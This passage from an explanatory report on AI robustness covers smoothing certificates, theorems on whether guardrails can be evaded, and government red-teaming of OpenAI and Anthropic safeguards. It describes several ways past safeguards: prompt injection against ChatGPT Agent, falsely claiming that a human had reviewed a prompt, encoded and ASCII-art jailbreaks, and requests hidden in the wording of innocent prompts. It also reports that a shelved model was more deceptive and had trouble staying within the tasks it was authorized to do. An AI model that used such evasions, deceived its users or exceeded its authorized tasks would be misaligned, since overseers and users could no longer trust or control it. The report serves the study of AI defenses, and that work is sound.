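where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve to its left. If *σ* is 0.5, *p_A* is 0.99 and *p_B* is 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, and *R* is about 1.16. No change to the picture of length less than 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

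#### Why a sample is enough

When an attacker shifts the picture, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with the original label can't fall far. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst case over all possible base classifiers. After a shift of length *d*, the original label has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹ by turning a point back into a share. In the example, the guaranteed probability falls from 99% to 91% after a shift of 0.5 and to 63% after a shift of 1. It reaches 50% at 1.16, and beyond that another label could become more likely.

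The program tests a finite number of noisy copies, yet the guarantee covers infinitely many altered pictures because the defender chooses the noise distribution. The attacker can move the center of the cloud but cannot control which noisy copies the program draws, so an ordinary sample is enough to estimate *p_A*. By contrast, a tester of chatbot prompts usually has to estimate how often a model fails on inputs that somebody else will choose.

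Averaging also gives the classifier the smoothness that ordinary networks lack. Under the smoothness condition from the section on finite testing, a margin of *f*(*x*) guarantees the same classification for every input within *f*(*x*)/*L* of *x*. For the smoothed classifier, the margin is Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) and *L* is 1/*σ*. The safe distance is therefore *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p_A*), which equals *R* when *p_B* is 1 − *p_A*. The defender knows *L* in advance for any base classifier.

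#### What limits the radius

The number of samples still limits the radius that the program can certify. Even if all *n* noisy copies get the same label, *p_A* may be below 1. At 99.9% confidence, the chance of a different label could still be about 6.9/*n* (the 3/*n* bound with a stricter confidence level). The largest radius the program can certify is therefore about 2.5*σ* for 1,000 samples, 3.2*σ* for 10,000, 3.8*σ* for 100,000 and 4.3*σ* for a million. Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one full-size photograph with 100,000 samples.

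More noise increases the radius for a given *p_A*, but it makes pictures harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures to reduce this problem. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier with the least noise labelled 67% of pictures correctly, and the one with the most noise labelled 44% correctly. The table gives the certified accuracy, which is the share of pictures with a correct label and a radius at least as large as the one shown. The last two columns give each radius in brightness steps on the scale of 0 to 255.

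| Radius | Certified accuracy | Change if spread evenly over 1,000 values | Change if spread evenly over all 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 4 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 8 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 16 | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 24 | 2.0 |

The attack on GoogLeNet in the first section shifted every value by about one step. On a picture of this size, that change has a length of about 1.5, so a certificate with a radius of 1.16 would not cover it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the formula without more information about the base classifier, because for any change longer than *R*, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

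### Faster and larger certificates

Engineers can also build smoothness into the network itself. If each layer's output changes by no more than its input does, the same holds for the whole network, and *L* is at most 1. The certified radius is then the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2, so a gap of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35. Calculating it takes only one run of the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to image classifiers with a billion parameters.

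Language models are harder to certify. Their central component, attention, uses parts of the input to set the weights on other parts. This in effect multiplies the input by itself, so no fixed *L* limits how fast the output can change. Replacements for attention exist that do have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of the older convolutional image networks.

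Certificates for image classifiers continue to improve. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.5% at a radius of 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a nearly ten times faster variant of smoothing, which replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network.

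### Is a certified radius what users need?

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that an attacked picture can also have a certificate. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a stop sign so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. The certificate for the altered picture may correctly guarantee that further small changes won't affect the wrong label.

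This objection applies mainly to certificates issued while a system is in use. In a laboratory, testers know the correct labels and start from unaltered pictures, so certified accuracy does measure how many pictures no attack within the radius could make the system misclassify. But the testers choose those pictures, and, as Goodfellow and Papernot note, nobody can list every legitimate picture a system will receive and certify the area around each. The guarantee covers every attack within the radius on the pictures in the test, but the certified accuracy on new pictures is still an estimate from a sample.

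Cullen and colleagues also object that attackers can use inputs outside the certified set. A slight rotation barely affects what a person sees, but it can change thousands of pixel values and exceed any practical radius. Certificates may also help an attacker who can see them, because they show which nearby pictures are not worth trying. The researchers worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to drop other protections, though they acknowledge the counterargument that partial protection is better than none. Their objections do not make any certificate false, but a buyer may mistake a claim about small pixel changes for a claim about security.

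Choosing the set is even harder for text. Cullen and colleagues mention certificates based on edit distance, the number of symbols an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Such a certificate could cover a few deliberate misspellings. But a jailbreak that wraps a request in a story may add hundreds of characters, and a prompt written from scratch has no original text from which to measure edit distance.

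### Proofs that an attack always exists

Mathematicians have proved, under various assumptions, that small harmful changes are unavoidable for image classifiers. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a simple example in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. Points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions and classified by whether their first coordinate is positive or negative. The squares of a point's *n* coordinates sum to 1, so each square is 1/*n* on average, and when *n* is large most points have a first coordinate very close to zero. With 150,000 dimensions, at least 99.7% of the points lie within about 0.05 of the boundary between the classes, while two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. A small push can therefore move almost any point into the other class.

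In this example the push also changes the correct answer, so a perfect classifier would be right before and after it. People still recognize the object in a photograph after changes that fool a network, which suggests that real pictures are not spread out like these points. Other results in the survey make different assumptions. One describes data on which every accurate network of a certain size is vulnerable, although a larger network could be both accurate and stable. Proofs of this kind explain why robustness is difficult, but they do not show that it is impossible for every design.

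#### Vassilev's theorem

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, makes a broader claim about language models. It applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth, to the guardrails of AI systems. According to an announcement by NIST, where Vassilev works, the paper proves that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust, so some prompt will always get a system to disregard its rules.

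The theorem is about checkers, programs that accept a statement only if they receive a valid proof of it. Vassilev uses the same word for guardrails. Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks, which is infinite if prompts can have any length. The theorem holds that for every checker there is a true statement about a prompt in Γ that the checker won't accept, whatever proof it receives. The statement in the proof is:

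> Every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits.

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts in Γ. A program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. If *n* is one million, writing it down takes 20 bits, and if the rest of the program takes 50,000 bits, the whole program is 50,020 bits long. If the search ever succeeded, this program would output *x*, even though the checker had accepted a proof that doing so takes more than a million bits. A reliable checker doesn't accept proofs of false statements, so the search never succeeds. The checker therefore accepts no proof of any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

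#### Does evasion follow?

This part of the argument is sound, but the proof doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, not about whether *x* asks for something harmful or whether a filter would stop it. Because *x* comes from Γ, the policy blocks it by definition. A filter can block *x* without proving anything about the programs that output it.

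No prompt can evade a filter that refuses every prompt, yet the theorem still applies to that filter, with Γ containing all prompts. The theorem also applies to a filter that accepts only 1,000 approved questions about the weather, which no prompt can evade either. The theorem alone therefore does not imply that a filter can be evaded. Proving that every *useful* filter can be evaded would require a premise about which prompts a filter must accept, and the theorem has none.

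Alan Turing's 1936 proof comes closer to supporting the argument. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. If prompts could contain programs of any length, and the harm depended on what those programs did, no filter could classify every prompt correctly. But a filter could still stop every harmful prompt by blocking everything it couldn't show to be harmless, though it would also block some legitimate requests.

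Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. In one of the proof's two cases, programs of *n* bits or fewer can output every blocked prompt. The statement is then false for all of these prompts, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, so a false statement does not satisfy it.

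The remaining case, in which the statement is true of some blocked prompt, may not help with realistic guardrails. A million tokens of English come to about four million characters, or 32 million bits. A program can output any prompt of that length by storing the text and printing it, so the statement can be true only if *n* is below roughly 32 million. But the contradiction requires *n* to be larger than the length of the search program, which includes the checker. If the checker is a classifier with a billion parameters of eight bits each, the search program has about eight billion bits. No *n* satisfies both conditions unless someone can rewrite the classifier as a far shorter program.

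If prompts have a maximum length, a perfect filter could exist as a list of every possible prompt with the right decision beside each. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a list, but it would be too long for anyone to write, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000,000 different prompts of a million tokens.

Vassilev's informal argument about ambiguity is more persuasive than the theorem. A historian, a student of cryptography and a thief could all ask how people break the encryption that banks use. A filter that sees only the text must treat all three alike, so it either blocks two legitimate users or lets the thief get an answer. NIST's advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating guardrails is also reasonable without the theorem. The experiment in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defenses supports that advice better than the theorem does.

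### Requests that a filter cannot read

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) rule out filters that refuse everything by requiring a filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability. They then show that, for some language models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from innocent ones.

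Their method uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver gets two numbers, *r* and *N*, and must square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in all, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *N* each time. As far as anyone knows, the solver has no shortcut and can't go faster by using more computers in parallel. The creator has a shortcut because *N* is the product of two prime numbers that only the creator knows.

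If *N* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, a solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator needs 2 to the power of 2^10, so the exponent is 1,024. Because 77 is 7 × 11, powers of 2 repeat after (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, so the creator can replace the exponent with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. The answer is 2^4, or 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody can feasibly find the factors of *N*, and *t* can be in the billions.

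The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a random string of bits. The attacker hides these bits in the wording of an innocent prompt. For example, if "hello" and "hi" are equally natural openings, choosing between them encodes one bit. A language model normally makes such choices at random, so a prompt whose choices follow a random-looking string appears no different from any other. The target model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

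The proof assumes that the filter can't carry out the *t* squarings, because it runs much faster than the model, and that it can't see the model's parameters when it checks a prompt. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved. Under these assumptions, the filter's decisions can't depend noticeably on whether a prompt contains a hidden request. If it accepts 99% of innocent prompts, it must accept about 99% of the harmful ones too.

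Evasion follows from these assumptions, so the argument is stronger than Vassilev's. But it applies to a model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that this behavior is contrived, but reply that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Attackers already use a simpler form of the idea. One jailbreak cited by Vassilev spells out forbidden words in pictures made of keyboard symbols, which works if the model can read the pictures and the filter can't.

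The theorem doesn't cover a filter that reads the model's internal activity, or one with as much computing time as the model. It also doesn't rule out blocking a harmful answer after the model writes it. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but it assumes that the harm in an answer is hidden in a puzzle. A plainly written recipe for a nerve agent doesn't meet that assumption, and the researchers agree that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognize.

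### Perfect defenses and recognizable ones

The theorems of Vassilev and of Ball and colleagues are about whether a perfect defense can exist, which is a separate question from whether tests can recognize a good one. Randomized smoothing shows that tests can do this even when the defense is imperfect. A smoothed classifier gets many pictures wrong, but a finite sample is enough to guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that small changes to a particular picture won't alter the classifier's output.

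Testing can also fail to show that a perfect defense is perfect. Suppose one filter refuses every prompt, and another refuses every prompt except a secret string of 20 tokens. Only the first is perfectly secure, because anyone who knows the string can get past the second. A tester who can only send prompts has almost no chance of telling them apart, because there are far too many possible strings to try. So passing any feasible number of such tests cannot by itself establish that a filter has no hole, and this argument requires neither Gödel's theorem nor cryptography.

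A tester who could read the second filter's code would see the exception immediately. The model built by Ball and colleagues is similar. If it finds no hidden request, it answers as an ordinary model would, so tests with ordinary prompts would reveal at most an unusually long response time, but its code contains instructions for solving puzzles.

Weaknesses in neural networks are rarely easy to see. Bastounis and colleagues describe pairs of networks that both classify a set of data perfectly and have almost identical parameters, yet one is stable under small changes and the other is not. Having the parameters helps a tester only if some method of analysis can tell two such networks apart. Exact verification can do this for small networks. In the 2026 competition, the transformers that classified images had fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the networks that generated images had up to 68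 million but took only five inputs. Large language models have billions of parameters and take long texts as input.

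## Does pre-release testing lead developers to harden their models?

Large language models are too large for current methods to prove them robust, so developers look for weaknesses and fix the ones they find. Hardening is any change to a model or its safeguards that makes attacks fail or take more effort. OpenAI and Anthropic have made many such changes after government testers reported problems, and in several cases the report clearly led to the fix. It is much harder to tell whether testing leaves models more robust than they would have been without it, because a developer that invites outsiders to attack its models probably cares about robustness anyway.

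### Repairs after a tester's report

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, operates a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI found two software flaws in it, but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the testers then got past those protections about half the time by combining the flaws with a prompt injection. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent could access and posed as the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

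A repair that fast and specific almost certainly resulted from the report. CAISI had studied an earlier version before release, but it found the flaws in the released product. The case is therefore good evidence for outside testing, but not for pre-release testing in particular.

AISI's work with OpenAI fits the description better. It began in May 2025 and covered the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and in GPT-5, which came out that August. AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers. Some of the vulnerabilities were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation.

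By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests. In normal use, it would probably have banned the attacker because of these flags before the jailbreak was finished.

OpenAI also used private testers. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts to get past ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. Sixteen of those attempts exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, and the company's engineers made fixes before launch.

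Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the weaknesses they found before and after release. Testers could get past the filters by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the prompt, and Anthropic patched this weakness. They also found a universal jailbreak that encoded a harmful conversation so that the filters didn't recognize it. Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

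These accounts come from the companies that made the repairs. NIST refers readers to both as evidence of concrete improvements, and AISI welcomed them in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, but government testers also have an interest in showing that their work is useful. Neither account gives attack success rates before and after the repairs, so readers can see that testing led to changes but not how much harder an attack became.

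OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does give such a measurement, for an attack that the company's own programs found. The programs searched for universal jailbreaks using computing power equivalent to about 80 years on a single A100, a common AI chip. The best jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities: with the filters off, an attacker using it completed 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak. With the filters on, the attacker completed 10.0%. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, the attacker completed none with the same jailbreak.

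### When a release depends on the result

A developer has a stronger reason to act on a test if a bad result can delay a release or make it conditional on better safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, works partly this way. It assigns each model a capability level in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and higher levels call for stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI reports that it significantly strengthened its protections as a result. OpenAI describes similar steps in June 2025, when its models were approaching the "High" level in biology.

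In both cases, the developer acted on evidence of what the model could do, not on a successful attack on its safeguards. A developer can therefore harden a model in response to testing that doesn't measure adversarial robustness.

Developers may release a model even after testers find successful attacks. When AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds in 2026, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, then made the model generally available in July. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

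OpenAI holds that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so safeguards should make them hard to find. That standard is reasonable, but it means that a developer can't decide whether to release a model based only on whether testers find a jailbreak. Someone must set, before the test, the minimum effort that an attack should require. AISI's "hours" can't be used directly to measure that effort, because its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the labels its classifiers assigned, none of which an ordinary attacker can see.

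Developers may also weaken one safeguard while strengthening others. On OpenAI's tests of trained refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biological requests, down slightly from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, while the share of harmless biological requests it answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. OpenAI's classifiers may have made up for the drop in safe responses, but the figures show that testing a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it improves.

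### Public comparison and government pressure

Published results could push developers to harden their models by embarrassing those whose models do badly. AISI's results have put little such pressure on developers. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI shared its results mainly with governments and companies until December 2025, and that report doesn't identify the systems it compares. FAR.AI, a research organization, named the models it tested in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which found more than a hundredfold difference in the cost of breaking four leading models.

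The repairs described above all followed private reports. The closest case involving publication is GAO's test of four chatbots. The companies reported improvements afterwards, but these could have had many causes. For example, a company could have reported a new filter that it was already planning.

Governments can also act on what they learn. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks (discussed below). OpenAI limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Either case would give other developers a reason to strengthen their safeguards before officials see a model, though it could equally give them a reason to show officials as little as possible.

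### AISI's findings across systems

The broadest public evidence on whether safeguards have improved is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information nearly as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

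The time needed to find one varied greatly. The first row of the table comes from AISI's report. The other two give rounded figures from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, an AISI red-teamer.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
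| One model, different kinds of harmful request | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |

AISI's widely repeated claim of a 40-fold improvement comes from the comparison in the first row. Two systems are too few to show a trend, and luck affects how long any one search takes. If experts find jailbreaks at random but at a steady average rate, and the two systems are equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first about once in 43 tries. A gap that large would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference if AISI had picked the pair in advance. But AISI presented the pair as an example, and if it had timed attacks on 30 equally hard systems, about 20 of the 435 possible pairs would differ by that much by chance.

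The testers broke the earlier system with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the later system, which suggests that more than luck was involved. The 40-fold figure therefore mostly compares the time needed to apply a known attack with the time needed to devise a new one. Anyone who obtains the new jailbreak can reuse it until the developer blocks it, so not every attacker must now work 40 times as long.

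Davies calls attack time a rough metric and points out that attackers also improve. If AISI's experts became more skilled during those six months, comparing the times understates how much harder the later system was to break.

#### Capability and effort

AISI found that a model's capability was a poor predictor of its robustness to attack, although researchers had once hoped that smarter models would recognize and resist attacks without special protection. AISI took the strongest attacks from its competition with Gray Swan and compared how well models resisted them with the models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models did slightly better, with a correlation of about 0.31, but GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

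AISI points out that a model's greater capability can help an attacker if the model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into developing, testing and deploying safeguards. The R² shows only that something other than capability explains most of the differences in robustness, and AISI didn't compare robustness with spending. The competition also tested agents against a range of attacks, whereas the 40-fold difference was in safeguards against biological misuse.

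The last row of the table supports AISI's view more directly. A single model took about 30 times as long to break on biological misuse as on other harms, even though its general capability is the same whatever the request. Companies have concentrated their protections on biological misuse. AISI notes that a category with few legitimate uses is also easier to defend without blocking ordinary users, which may explain part of the gap.

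### Did testing cause the effort?

Even if effort makes models more robust, testing may not cause developers to make that effort. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the best-documented repairs, volunteered for government testing, gave the testers unusually deep access, and ran large testing programs of their own. Companies like these might have built strong safeguards even if AISI and CAISI didn't exist.

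Developers had reasons besides pre-release testing to harden their models. A company whose agent lets strangers take over customers' accounts may lose those customers or face lawsuits, and one whose chatbot helps someone make a weapon could face severe restrictions. In May 2025, AISI started attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards, and in June OpenAI announced stronger ones because its models were becoming more capable in biology. A rise in robustness that summer could be due to AISI's testing, to OpenAI's response to those growing capabilities, or to both.

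Testing doesn't harden every model. AISI found that basic jailbreaks anyone could find still worked on some very recent systems. If their developers had AISI's earlier findings and did little with them, this would be evidence against the idea that testing leads to hardening, but AISI doesn't say who the developers were or what it had told them.

Outside testers find vulnerabilities that the developer missed, which is the best evidence that their testing helps. Besides its automated search, OpenAI had four private organizations attack GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and it fixed everything they found before launch. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests. Without AISI's reports, some of the jailbreaks that OpenAI then blocked would probably have remained at launch.

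Fixing a failure that testers found protects the public only if an attacker would otherwise have found it, or a similar one that the same fix blocks. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI's special access in 2025 exposed some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. The number of fixes is therefore evidence that testing changed the developer's behavior, but it may exaggerate the gain in security.

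#### What comparison would isolate the effect?

An easy first step would be for developers to list known weaknesses before they receive an outside report. If testers report 20 weaknesses and 12 are already on the list, the testers can take credit for at most eight. Even eight could be too many, because the developer might have found some of them later without help.

A better study would compare developers over time. CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 but signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only in May 2026. An independent team could attack successive models from both groups and keep its methods secret from all five companies. Suppose the time to find a jailbreak rose from one hour to four for the three companies that joined in 2026, and from two hours to six for OpenAI and Anthropic. If the time for the three companies would have tripled anyway, as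 it did for OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimated effect of starting government testing would be an increase of about a third.

That estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. A company might sign an agreement just as it starts to invest more in safeguards, and the effect of that investment would then be mistaken for an effect of testing. With only five companies, one unusual product could also change the result.

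Randomization would deal with the first problem. A developer could list ten categories of harmful request and have one team test an unreleased model on five of them, chosen at random. After the developer fixed the weaknesses found, a second team would attack all ten categories without knowing which had been tested. If the model resisted better in the tested categories, testing would be the likely reason. Some fixes would also protect the other five categories, so the study would tend to underestimate the effect of testing. Because it would be dangerous to leave a category such as biological weapons untested, developers could limit the experiment to less dangerous requests or run it on a prototype that they test fully afterwards.

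In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI, which briefly created something close to a natural experiment. The reported reason was unrelated to the models' robustness, so comparing them with the companies' earlier and later models would avoid some of the usual bias. However, the request covered few models and lasted less than three weeks, and US officials planned to run their own tests.

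### Pressures against thorough testing

Some outside testers now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several groups may have to share one connection and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large test. A developer that hears about a weakness a day before launch can patch the specific attack or postpone the release, but it can't redesign its safeguards in time.

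Testing also costs more as models improve. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, which would require unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the company would be bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. This affects tests of capability more than tests of safeguards, but the same organizations often do both.

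Outside testers depend on AI companies for access to their models. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organization METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes short deadlines and limited access to this dependence. A tester who publishes a harsh report or insists on more time risks losing access to the next model. The effect on published results is hard to measure because the public can't see which criticisms testers chose to leave out.

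Governments can lose access too. The 2024 US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic promised CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to new models before and after release (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). AISI's access was also voluntary, and it turned out to depend on the US government as well as the companies.

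On September 22, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026), citing *Politico*, reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A US official told *Politico* that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already declined to submit another model to AISI in September.

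The administration reversed the request by October 11, according to a *Telegraph* story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again give AISI early access, but they don't have to. By then, AISI had lost its chance to test the September models before their public release.

### A voluntary framework and a legal duty

A US executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by the August deadline. Developers can choose whether to take part. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, not how well its safeguards resist attack.

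The tests could still lead to hardening if developers expect the government to restrict a dangerous model that lacks strong protections. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice. The order gives the government access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, though CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding which organizations could use new models first. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers have a general reason to be careful, but they have no target to meet because they don't know what result would trigger a restriction.

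Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs to this class. Its preamble calls for evaluation especially before a model first goes on the market, and allows internal or independent testers. As adopted, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026.

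The duty applies to developers who would not have volunteered, so over time it could provide better evidence on whether testing causes hardening. It also requires them to reduce the risks they identify, and a company that documents a serious weakness and ignores it would be in a poor legal position. But the Act sets no maximum attack success rate. A developer that tests its own model also has some incentive not to search too hard, because each weakness it finds creates work and may delay a release.

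### Models held back in late 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held models back for safety reasons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

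The decision shows that a bad test result can stop a release at a leading company even when no law requires it. But the problem was the model's own conduct, which is separate from its resistance to attack, because a model can deceive its user without being attacked and can be vulnerable to jailbreaks even if it otherwise behaves well. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's decision was more closely related to attacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Because release now depends on hardening, the company's engineers have a strong commercial reason to improve the filters. How much the pause achieves will depend on how Anthropic decides that the filters are good enough.

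Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. It gives the company time to strengthen its protections before a more capable model exists, but it is not a response to a failed robustness test.

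## Does hardening against known attacks stop new ones?

A fix for a reported attack may block only that attack, block the whole family it belongs to, or make attacks of every kind take more effort. Suppose a jailbreak hides a harmful request in a simple cipher. A narrow fix blocks that cipher, a broader fix also blocks Morse code, and a general improvement makes unrelated attacks such as role-play jailbreaks harder to find. Rerunning the reported attack can confirm only that the fix blocks that attack. To check for broader protection, testers have to try variants the developer hasn't seen, or measure how long new attackers take to succeed from scratch.

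A developer can also improve a test score without making the model much more robust. Suppose 1,000 different jailbreaks work on a model and a test suite contains 50 of them. If the developer blocks exactly those 50, the attack success rate on the suite falls from 100% to zero, just as it would if the developer had blocked all 1,000. But 950 jailbreaks still work, and an attacker who picks at random from the original 1,000 needs only about 5% more attempts on average.

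*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) argues that collections of known attacks are so small that models quickly overfit to them, learning the particular patterns in the collection while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. Keeping some attacks back for testing helps only until the developer starts revising the model in response to the results.

### The attacks on KataGo

The clearest experiments on this question come from the board game Go. Every game has a winner, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded, and attackers can make only legal moves. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and a larger search makes it stronger.

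In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat one fixed version of KataGo. A program that learns from self-play predicts its opponent's moves as if they were its own. The attacking programs instead predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network, which they could run on any position but without access to its parameters. They started out playing random moves against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as they began to win.

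The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the outcome can still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

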